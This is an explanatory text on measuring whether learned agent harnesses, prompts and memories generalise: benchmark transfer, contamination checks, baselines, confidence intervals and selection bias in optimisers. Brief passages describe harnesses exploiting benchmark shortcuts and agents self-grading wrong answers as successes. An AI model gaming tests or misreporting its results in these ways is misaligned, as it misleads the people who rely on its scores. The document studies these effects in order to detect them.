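Xia and colleagues went further by changing the benchmark. They had an agent make three attempts at each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real changes to code repositories. Their method, TransHarness, compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes a rule with a trigger and advice. For example, a rule might trigger when a test passes and advise checking for requirements that the test did not cover. The method replays each trigger on transcripts from other tasks and discards rules that fire almost everywhere, or more often on successes than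 on failures. A separate review removes advice that depends on the original task's solution.

They then froze the harness and ran it on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the solver model, the starting harness succeeded in 73.2% of attempts. TransHarness and three earlier methods changed this as follows, in percentages of all attempts:

| Method | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net change |
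|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the training tasks, so its gain became a loss on the new benchmark. (RRSI would not have adopted the harness in this comparison, since none of its candidates met its own acceptance rule.) The methods rescued similar numbers of failures and differed mainly in how many successes they spoiled. This matters more when the starting system is strong:

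net gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Here p is the starting success rate, r is the share of failures that the change rescues, and q is the share of successes that it spoils. TransHarness rescued 48% of failures and spoiled 13% of successes. At a starting rate of 73%, spoiling 18% of successes would have cancelled the gain. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so some of these outcomes would probably have flipped without the change.

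The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2-point gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8, so the gain could be due to chance. TransHarness improved the score in all 12 combinations of three solver models, two types of harness and two test benchmarks. That is better evidence than any one result, though the combinations are not independent because they share test tasks. The gain was larger, at 14.6 points, on the 16 DeepSWE tasks that combined requirements in a way absent from training, and its interval, from 6.2 to 25.0, excludes zero.

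### When the test lacks the errors that the artefact repairs

A sound rule can show no gain because the test gives it nothing to do. Xia and colleagues express the gain from a rule as a product:

gain = a × v

The share of attempts that the rule affects is a, and the average change in success on those attempts is v. Suppose a rule affects 40% of training attempts and raises success on them by 10 percentage points, for an overall gain of 4 points. If it affects only 5% of attempts on a new benchmark, with the same effect on each, the overall gain is half a point. A gain that small would be hard to detect in a small study, so the rule would appear not to transfer.

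Xu's main experiment shows how much this can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol improved a 49-line harness using 60 training tasks from each of five benchmarks. The harness from the first run gained 5.0 points on unseen tasks from those benchmarks and an average of 12.5 points on five other benchmarks, with an interval from 8.6 to 16.3. The retained share is therefore about 250%, which at first sight looks like remarkable generalisation.

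Nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over a fixed collection of web pages, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model. Some searches returned millions of characters, which exceeded the model's input limit and ended the attempt on 65 of the 100 tasks. The new harness shortened long outputs, and the model solved 57 of those 65 tasks with it. On the other four benchmarks, this error occurred in at most 4% of tasks, and the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Without BrowseComp-Plus, the retained share is about 31%.

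Cutting long outputs is a general repair rather than a memorised answer, but its measured gain depends on which benchmarks are tested. A study that used only BrowseComp-Plus would have reported a gain of 56 points, while one that left it out would have found almost no gain. Researchers can count how often the starting system makes the error that the repair fixes on each benchmark, and report each benchmark's gain separately.

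### When separate families share a quirk

Problem families on different topics can still share a quirk of the benchmark. In the Treasury documents that Zhu and colleagues used, 95% of unit statements, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness that looks for units only there would do well on questions about any of the documents, although the task doesn't require units to appear there. Splitting the questions by document would therefore not expose the shortcut. Ding and colleagues found shortcuts in LiveMath and ALFWorld that also worked on held-out tests.

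Zhu and colleagues test for such quirks by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks while keeping the tasks and answers fixed. They compare the gain over the starting harness before and after the change, rather than raw scores, because the change could make the tasks harder for both harnesses.

One study built a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks with known shortcuts, then removed the shortcuts. HarnessEvolve, a method that checks its edits on held-out tasks, gained 11.7 points with the shortcuts in place and 3.0 without them (interval −1.4 to 7.7). The starting harness scored 82% with the shortcuts and 15% without them, so the solver model had relied on them before any learning. The tasks without shortcuts were also far harder, which could explain part of the drop in gain.

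On SWE-Bench Pro, reformatting the issues and reordering the fields in tool outputs cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8. This result comes from only 21 test tasks, so it is suggestive at best. This kind of test also depends on someone thinking of the right change. Zhu and colleagues gave this job to a second agent, which looks for a damaging change after each edit. The resulting harness kept 10.5 points of an 11.4-point gain under the same reformatting and reordering.

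### When the solver model has already seen the test

Splitting the learner's data does not change what the solver model was originally trained on. If that training included the test problems, the model may recall some memorised answers even without the artefact. Subtracting the baseline score removes only part of this effect, because the artefact may improve the model's recall of those answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, studied reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, improved on the MATH-500 benchmark even when the rewards were random, but Llama 3.1 8B did not.

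To check for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem and had it continue. On MATH-500, Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in the newer LiveMathBench. It completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 edition.

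Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The comparison is imperfect because being new to the model is not the only way long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score.

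This experiment changed weights and did not test prompts, but a prompt could plausibly have a similar effect, for instance by fixing the answer format or encouraging the model to recall a known solution. The best protection is to use problems written or generated after the solver model's training ended, and to repeat the test with a model from another family. The completion check is useful for older benchmarks, but it can only confirm exposure, not rule it out, because a model that cannot finish a problem word for word may still have read a paraphrase of it or its solution.

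## Reading an accuracy drop against a baseline

A study with both familiar and shifted test sets can report how far accuracy falls between them. Suppose a solver model with an optimised prompt gets 80% of the in-distribution problems right and 50% of the shifted ones. The 30-point drop could be a sign of memorising, but to tell whether the prompt's benefit transferred, we also need the model's accuracy on both sets without the prompt.

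Say that the model alone scores 60% in distribution. Its score after the shift could be any of these:

| Model alone, in distribution | Model alone, shifted | In-distribution gain | Transferred gain | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 10 points | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 20 points | 0 points | 0% |
| 60% | 55% | 20 points | −5 points | −25% |

Accuracy drops by 30 points in all three rows. In the first, the prompt helps on both the original and the new problems, though half as much on the new ones. In the second, none of the gain transfers to the new problems. In the third, the prompt lowers accuracy on the new problems, so they are better solved without it.

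The quantities are related by simple arithmetic:

drop with the prompt = drop without it + (in-distribution gain − transferred gain)

In the first row, this is 30 = 20 + (20 − 10). The solver model would have lost 20 points without the prompt, so the prompt accounts for only the other 10. In the third row, the model alone loses 5 points and the prompt accounts for 25.

Ranking systems by their drop can also favour a worse system. In the first row, the model alone has the smaller drop but scores lower on both test sets. A system that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions has no drop.

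The retained share also has weaknesses, because it is a ratio. If a prompt gains 2 points in distribution and 3 after the shift, its retained share is 150%, although a handful of problems could account for both gains. A prompt that lowers accuracy by 8 points in distribution and 4 after the shift has a retained share of 50%. The share is therefore meaningful only alongside the two gains.

### Ceilings, floors and log-odds

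A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a system's errors, while a rise from 90% to 100% removes all of them. A gain of 10 points therefore means different things on easy and hard test sets. One way to allow for this is to compare log-odds, where p is the accuracy:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the first row of the table, the prompt raises the odds of a right answer from 1.5 to 4 in distribution, a log-odds gain of 0.981, and from 0.67 to 1 under shift, a gain of 0.405. The retained share is 0.405/0.981, or about 0.41, compared with 0.50 when the gains are measured in percentage points.

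The percentage-point and log-odds scales differ much more near a ceiling. Suppose a prompt lifts accuracy from 50% to 75% in distribution, and from 90% to 96.4% on a shifted set that is easier. The prompt triples the odds of a correct answer on both sets, so it keeps all of its gain in log-odds but only 26% of its gain in percentage points.

Near a floor, log-odds can overstate how much of a gain remains. If the shifted problems are so hard that the prompt in the first example only raises accuracy from 2% to 4%, it would retain 10% of its gain in points and 73% in log-odds. On a test of 200 problems, that is a difference between four right answers and eight, which could easily be luck. Log-odds magnify small differences near 0% and 100%, and are infinite at either end.

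Percentage points are better for estimating how many more problems a prompt will solve. Log-odds are better for comparing tests of unequal difficulty, but only if greater difficulty lowers different systems' log-odds by about the same amount, which takes more than one baseline to check.

Multiple-choice tests have a floor above zero, because guessing earns some marks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, allow for this by measuring how much of a system's accuracy above chance survives a change to the test:

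share kept = (accuracy after − c) / (accuracy before − c)

Here c is the accuracy of random guessing. If the problems in the first example had four options each, c would be 25%. The system with the prompt would keep 25/55 of its above-chance accuracy, or 45%, and the model alone would keep 15/35, or 43%. By this measure the shift hurts both about equally, even though accuracy drops by 30 points with the prompt and 20 without it.

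A change to the test can also bias a model towards one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the questions. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance, but this rose to 49% after they corrected for its preferred answer. Part of an accuracy drop can therefore come from this bias, which a prompt might correct without teaching the model anything about the task.

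### Paired confidence intervals

Suppose that the shifted test set has 200 problems, of which the solver model gets 100 right with the prompt and 80 without it. Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way, and the two intervals overlap. That comparison wastes information, because both systems attempted the same problems. A paired analysis counts the problems on which they disagree. If the prompt rescues b problems, spoils s others and the test has n problems in all:

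gain = (b − s) / n

standard error = √(b + s − (b − s)²/n) / n

A 10-point gain has a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points if it comes from 30 problems rescued and 10 spoiled, but 0.3 to 19.7 if it comes from 60 rescued and 40 spoiled. A reader who knows only the two accuracies cannot tell these cases apart, so studies should also report how many problems were rescued and how many were spoiled.

The retained share is even less certain, because both of its gains are estimates. Suppose the in-distribution test also has 200 problems, and the prompt turns 50 wrong answers right and 10 right answers wrong. Fieller's method, a standard way to find an interval for a ratio, then puts the retained share between about 19% and 95%. The 400 problems are therefore enough to show that some of the gain transferred, but not whether about a fifth or nearly all of it did.

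These formulas treat the problems as independent, so a bootstrap is safer when problems come in families. A bootstrap builds many test sets by sampling from the real one with replacement, recalculates the result on each, and gives the range that covers most of the results. It should sample whole families and keep each problem's results with and without the prompt together.

### Accuracy on the line

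Comparing a prompt with a single baseline shows whether the prompt helped, but not whether the gain carried over to out-of-distribution data as well as an ordinary improvement of the same size would. Image recognition researchers developed a way to measure this using many baselines.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and repeating the labelling process. Every model was still less accurate on the new test sets than on the originals. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%.

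The obvious suspicion was that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues set out three possible sources of the drop: that kind of tuning, a systematic difference between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain about one point. If tuning were to blame, later models should have gained less and less on the new images, but their rankings hardly changed. The results for ImageNet lay close to a straight line:

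new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one extra point on the new one. AlexNet, an early network, ranked 64th on both tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest images from their pool.

Even in this careful replication, the two test sets were not equally difficult. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the way it used people's ratings to match image quality had introduced a statistical bias. After they collected new ratings and corrected the bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most prompt studies match their test sets far less carefully, so some of any drop they report may come from harder problems.

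### Effective robustness

If models normally fall on a line, a model above it has done better on the shifted test than its in-distribution accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

The function β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The fit is usually better in log-odds than in percentages, so the line has this form, where x is the in-distribution accuracy and w and k come from fitting the baseline models:

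log-odds(β(x)) = w × log-odds(x) + k

Taori and colleagues gave an example of two models tested under a distribution shift. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses less accuracy, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test. They therefore also reported relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with an intervention minus the shifted accuracy without it. The transferred gain is calculated the same way.

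A model can gain effective robustness while losing accuracy on shifted data. Models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that used neighbouring frames from videos. Yet for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models had lost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted ones. Across 204 models, the only intervention that gave robustness to several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and it did not always work.

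The earlier prompt example can show the opposite conflict. If many ordinary prompts for the solver model lie on a line with w = 1 through the model's own scores of 60% and 40%, the line predicts that a prompt scoring 80% in distribution will score 64% after the shift. The optimised prompt scores 50%, so its effective robustness is −14 points, although its transferred gain is +10. It helps with the new problems, but less than an ordinary prompt with the same in-distribution score would.

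This verdict depends on the slope w. If w were 0.41, the line would predict 50% and the effective robustness would be zero. The retained share in log-odds is the slope between two points, the model alone and the model with the prompt. A retained share of 0.41 is poor if ordinary improvements have a slope of 1, but normal if they have a slope of 0.4. A single baseline is not enough to determine the slope of ordinary improvements.

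### Where the line fails

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the pattern on more than 3,000 trained models. For 1,060 models evaluated on CIFAR-10 and one of its replications, a line relating the two accuracies, on a scale similar to log-odds, accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on the replication. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

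Some shifts had no such line. One set of models learned to spot tumours in tissue images and was tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. In-distribution accuracy was almost useless for predicting accuracy on the new hospital's images, where models that scored 95% in distribution ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives conditions under which a linear trend must appear. The models have to agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and the shift must not be too large. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of problems would both be right on 64% if their errors were unrelated. Real image classifiers are both right more often than that.

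Models that rise above the line seem to break the first condition. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied image models pretrained on large datasets as they were fine-tuned on a benchmark. Partway through, these models had high effective robustness and correctly classified 10% of the examples that every standard model got wrong. The advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued and, on the replicated test sets, vanished by the end, even though accuracy was still rising on both the original and the shifted test. None of these studies tested whether prompt optimisation behaves similarly. If it does, an early version of a prompt could transfer better, relative to its accuracy, than the final one.

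The choice of in-distribution test can reverse the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The shifted test was Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the in-distribution test was from ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was from YFCC. A model does relatively badly on a test drawn from the other group's data, so the line predicts a low shifted score, which the model then exceeds.

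Shi and colleagues solved this by predicting shifted accuracy from both in-distribution tests, which makes the baseline a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on a replication of CIFAR-10, the apparent advantage of ImageNet models shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem arises when comparing a prompt learned on algebra with one learned on geometry. If algebra is the only in-distribution test, the geometry prompt may look robust because its expected score is too low.

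In the worst case, higher accuracy in distribution goes with lower accuracy after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this by combining wrong labels with misleading features. In one experiment they trained more than 400 versions of image models on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the object shown, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy in distribution had lower accuracy after the shift. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the model had memorised them all. In a simpler setting, adding more mislabelled data raised accuracy in distribution and lowered it after the shift.

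An agent's memory could meet both conditions. Its notes may record wrong answers as successes, particularly if the agent grades its own work, and they may tie lessons to irrelevant details of the old tasks. But Sanyal and colleagues changed model weights, so their result is a reason to test for this reversal in memories but doesn't show that it happens there.

### Fitting a line to prompts

None of these studies fitted a line to different prompts for one fixed language model. Anyone who wants to do so should first make sure of several things:

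- There are enough baseline prompts, and their accuracies cover a wide range. The smallest collection behind one of Miller and colleagues' precise trends had 39 models. An optimiser's candidates often score within a few points of each other, and on a 200-problem test each score is uncertain by 5 to 7 points, which would hide any slope.
- The baselines are ordinary prompts, such as plain instructions written by different people or prompts with varying numbers of examples. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to standard models and then judged the special ones against it.
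- Every prompt uses the same solver model, problems and marking. Results from several solver models would widen the range, but the line would then describe how models differ, not how prompts do.
- The in-distribution scores come from a separate test set, because scores from the selection set are inflated.
- The in-distribution test suits all the prompts. If they come from different training families, each family needs its own test, as in Shi and colleagues' method.
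- The line correctly predicts the shifted scores of some ordinary prompts left out of the fit.

Different prompts for the same solver model probably often produce the same answers, so Mania and Sra's first condition may be easy to meet. A harness that answers from a stored table without calling the model is an exception, since its mistakes need not resemble the model's. If the conditions fail, the paired gain over a plain baseline is still valid, because it does not depend on a linear trend between accuracies.

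### New and altered arithmetic problems

Researchers have also tried to detect memorisation by changing a benchmark slightly and checking whether accuracy drops. Much of this work used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Its questions have been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so could not have trained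 on it, did about equally well on both sets. These results provide a baseline by suggesting that a model that had not adapted to GSM8K should show little or no drop in accuracy on GSM1k.

Accuracy dropped by up to 8 points for some models, including nearly every size of Phi and Mistral. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

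Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability, while models known to have seen a few of the problems showed little drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or used the benchmark to choose between model versions. A drop can therefore be a sign that a model has adapted to a benchmark without showing that it memorised the questions.

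In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They ran 25 models on the resulting 50 test sets of 100 questions each. Scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, and for 21 models the score on the original questions was towards the high end of that model's range across the sets. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did, and adding clauses to a question lowered them further.

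Accuracy fell most when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but was not. In a problem about picking kiwis, for instance, a model would subtract five because the question mentioned that five of the kiwis were small. Adding such clauses lowered one model's accuracy by more than 65 points. Most models did not recover the lost accuracy when given eight worked versions of the same question, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for the view that the language models of the time matched patterns from their training and did not reason logically.

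The variation between sets is weak evidence for that. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores over 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if the model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others, but a 12-point gap is not surprising in itself. The results from the 21 models are also not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, most models would show a drop for that reason.

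*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports the same comparison for 20 models. Only eight showed a statistically significant effect when each model was analysed separately, and for five of those, the effect was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. A small effect could still exist in the other models, but the size of the drop depended on the prompt as well as the problem.

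Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tests models on GSM8K problems rewritten to change their meaning. With no filter on how much the problems had changed, accuracy fell by about 1% for Grok 3, which could be chance, and by almost 5% for Llama 3.1 405B. On the most heavily changed versions, accuracy fell by 12% to 14% for all five models. Larger changes may expose a greater reliance on familiar wording, or they may make the problems harder. A study would need a difficulty check like the one for GSM1k to distinguish between these explanations.

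Even plain rewording needs such a check. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had one language model rephrase science questions for another, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Navarro Carranza read the paraphrases and found that some had added or lost information despite automatic checks. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been reasonable answers to a different question.

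### Does sensitivity to small changes reveal memorising?

In April 2026, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made a broader claim for this kind of test. They argue that a model which has memorised a problem will fail abruptly when the problem changes slightly, while a model that has learned the underlying pattern will get worse gradually, if at all. They tested eight open models for writing code on 19 benchmarks. They rephrased instructions or renamed variables in five increasingly strong steps, and scored each problem by the largest fall between neighbouring steps:

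sensitivity = the maximum, over all steps, of (performance at one step − performance at the next)

StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on one set of programming problems, while most models were below 0.4. Djiré and colleagues thought StarCoder might have memorised the problems. On CVEFixes, a set of known security flaws that other researchers suspected had leaked into training data, every model had a sensitivity below 0.1. To Djiré and colleagues, this suggested that the models had learned general patterns of vulnerability.

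Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity has other causes, such as a model lacking the knowledge to handle the altered version. The formula can also raise sensitivity, because it takes the largest of several noisy differences, which tends to be above zero even when the changes have no effect.

Low sensitivity is also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues note that a model which has seen a problem many times may tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything general. A model that called every piece of code vulnerable would have zero sensitivity.

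Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested more directly what robustness means in November 2026. In their main benchmark, MNLI, systems must decide whether a first sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted all the nouns, which should make many of the questions impossible to answer. Systems that answered without reasoning first still kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a similar benchmark whose writers had tried to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

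MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models could have memorised it. They could also have used shortcuts, since the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer. Words such as "not" and "never", for example, are common in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested these two explanations against each other. If the models relied on memorisation, the deletions should reduce accuracy less on questions whose text appeared in a model's training data. Across 80 comparisons, they found no consistent advantage for those questions.

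They then collected 368 new questions that no model could have seen, some in the style of MNLI and some written to avoid its usual clues. When they deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style questions (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they instead deleted small words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the other questions. Shortcuts can explain this pattern, but memorising cannot, because the questions were new to the models. Most of the new questions had only one human annotator, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

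The models could also do the task properly. With the sentences intact, they correctly answered 93% to 98% of the questions that lacked the usual clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to altered input proves neither understanding nor memorising, because robustness depends on which clues remain.

Djiré and colleagues made changes that a person would ignore, so a capable system should keep its score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed words that a person would need, so a system that relies on meaning should lose accuracy. The November result therefore doesn't rule out memorising as a contributor to StarCoder's high sensitivity. But it does undermine the inference from low sensitivity to general learning, including for CVEFixes, because a shortcut can still work after variables are renamed.

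The useful measure of a learned prompt or memory is again its difference from the baseline. Suppose a solver model's accuracy on a set of word problems is 60% without a memory and 80% with one, and changing the numbers in the problems lowers these scores to 55% and 57%. The memory's gain has shrunk from 20 points to 2, which suggests that most of it depended on the original numbers. Even if the gain had stayed at 20 points, it could have come from stored formulas.

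## How choosing the best candidate inflates a gain

A gain can shrink on new problems even if the prompt contains nothing memorised. Suppose four prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and an optimiser scores them on 16 problems. If their scores are independent, the best of the four will typically get about 10 right, or 63%. The optimiser keeps that prompt and reports 63%, but the prompt's accuracy on new problems is still 50%.

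The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) gives this effect as a reason for agent studies to repeat trials and report error bars.

### The size of the effect

Hu and Tang derived a formula for one round of a learning loop, in which the loop scores K candidate rewrites and the current instruction on the same n problems. A candidate's measured gain over the current instruction has three parts:

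measured gain = true gain + c + own luck

A candidate's true gain is the change in accuracy over all problems of this kind, and it varies between candidates with a standard deviation of s. The error c is the same for every candidate because the loop compares them all with the same current instruction. If that instruction scores lower on these n problems than it would over all problems of this kind, c raises every candidate's measured gain.

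The part of a candidate's score due to its own luck has variance v/n, where n is the number of problems and v is half the variance, across problems, of the difference between two candidates' marks. If two equally accurate candidates get different marks on 20% of problems, v is 0.1.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. The measured gains in a round vary around their average with a variance of s² + v/n. The shared error c moves them all together, so it does not affect this spread.
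2. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the best of K lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The winner's lead over the average candidate is therefore κ × √(s² + v/n).
3. True differences between candidates account for a share s²/(s² + v/n) of this lead. Luck accounts for the rest, (v/n)/(s² + v/n).
4. Multiplying the lead by luck's share, and adding the average shared error E[c], gives the amount by which the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain:

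overstatement = κ × (v/n) / √(s² + v/n) + E[c]

On problems that the loop has not used before, E[c] is zero. With four candidates, v = 0.1 and s = 2 points (0.02), the formula gives:

| Selection problems | Winner's lead over the average candidate | Share due to luck | Overstatement | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.4 points | 94% | 7.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 64 | 4.6 points | 80% | 3.6 points | 0.9 points |
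| 256 | 2.9 points | 49% | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |

Using more problems makes the reported gain more accurate and helps the loop find a better candidate. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, rising to 13.6 points with 16 candidates and 16 problems.

The winning candidate's real lead is over the average candidate, which may be worse than the current instruction. Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points. With 16 problems, the winner would on average appear 1.4 points better than the current instruction but really be about 6.5 points worse. With 256 problems, it would appear about 4 points worse, so the loop would usually reject it.

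Harmful rewrites like these are common. Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out problems and found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to adopt it. Adopting only candidates with a positive measured gain adds more bias, because a harmful rewrite passes only when luck raises its measured gain above zero. For example, if a single rewrite is truly worse by one standard error, its luck averages zero over all trials but 1.53 standard errors over the trials where the loop adopts it.

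### Inflation over complete runs

Hu and Tang then tested complete loops, after writing down their design and hypotheses. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. Each loop used the same selection set throughout and followed the greedy rule, which adopts the best rewrite whenever it beats the current instruction.

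The proposing model saw failures only from a separate pool of problems, so it could not copy answers from the selection set. These are the average results of eight runs per setting, in points:

| Solver model and task | Held-out gain, 16 problems | Inflation, 16 problems | Held-out gain, 256 problems | Inflation, 256 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
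| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Choosing the best candidate inflated the gain by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection problems and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no clear difference on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 problems, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

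An inflated gain can still be partly real, as the TREC loops made large real gains even with 16 problems. Inflation matters most when there is little left to gain. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 selection problems, the loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points.

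### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same thing happens in widely used optimisers. Hu and Tang tested GEPA and MIPROv2, which writes a fixed set of instructions and then uses a statistical search to decide which to score next. Qwen3.5-4B was the solver model and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table gives average gains over five runs, in points:

| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | Reported gain, 16 problems | Held-out gain, 16 problems | Reported gain, 256 problems | Held-out gain, 256 problems |
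|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, its own earlier best | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own earlier best | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These results concern the scores GEPA uses to choose a prompt, which a user might take as a forecast of the prompt's accuracy. They do not undermine GEPA's published gains, because Agrawal and colleagues measured those on separate test sets.

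GEPA's held-out gain did not grow with the size of the selection set. Scoring a candidate on 16 problems uses less of the budget than scoring it on 256, so GEPA could make about ten times as many rewriting attempts with the smaller set. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2 chose from the same instructions in both conditions, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC.

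Noise can also make an optimiser pass over a better prompt. In the 16-problem TREC runs that started from a one-sentence prompt, GEPA returned prompts that were on average 4.9 points less accurate than the best candidate Hu and Tang checked. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) proposes reporting this loss separately from the improvement lost to a limited budget.

### When every round reuses the same problems

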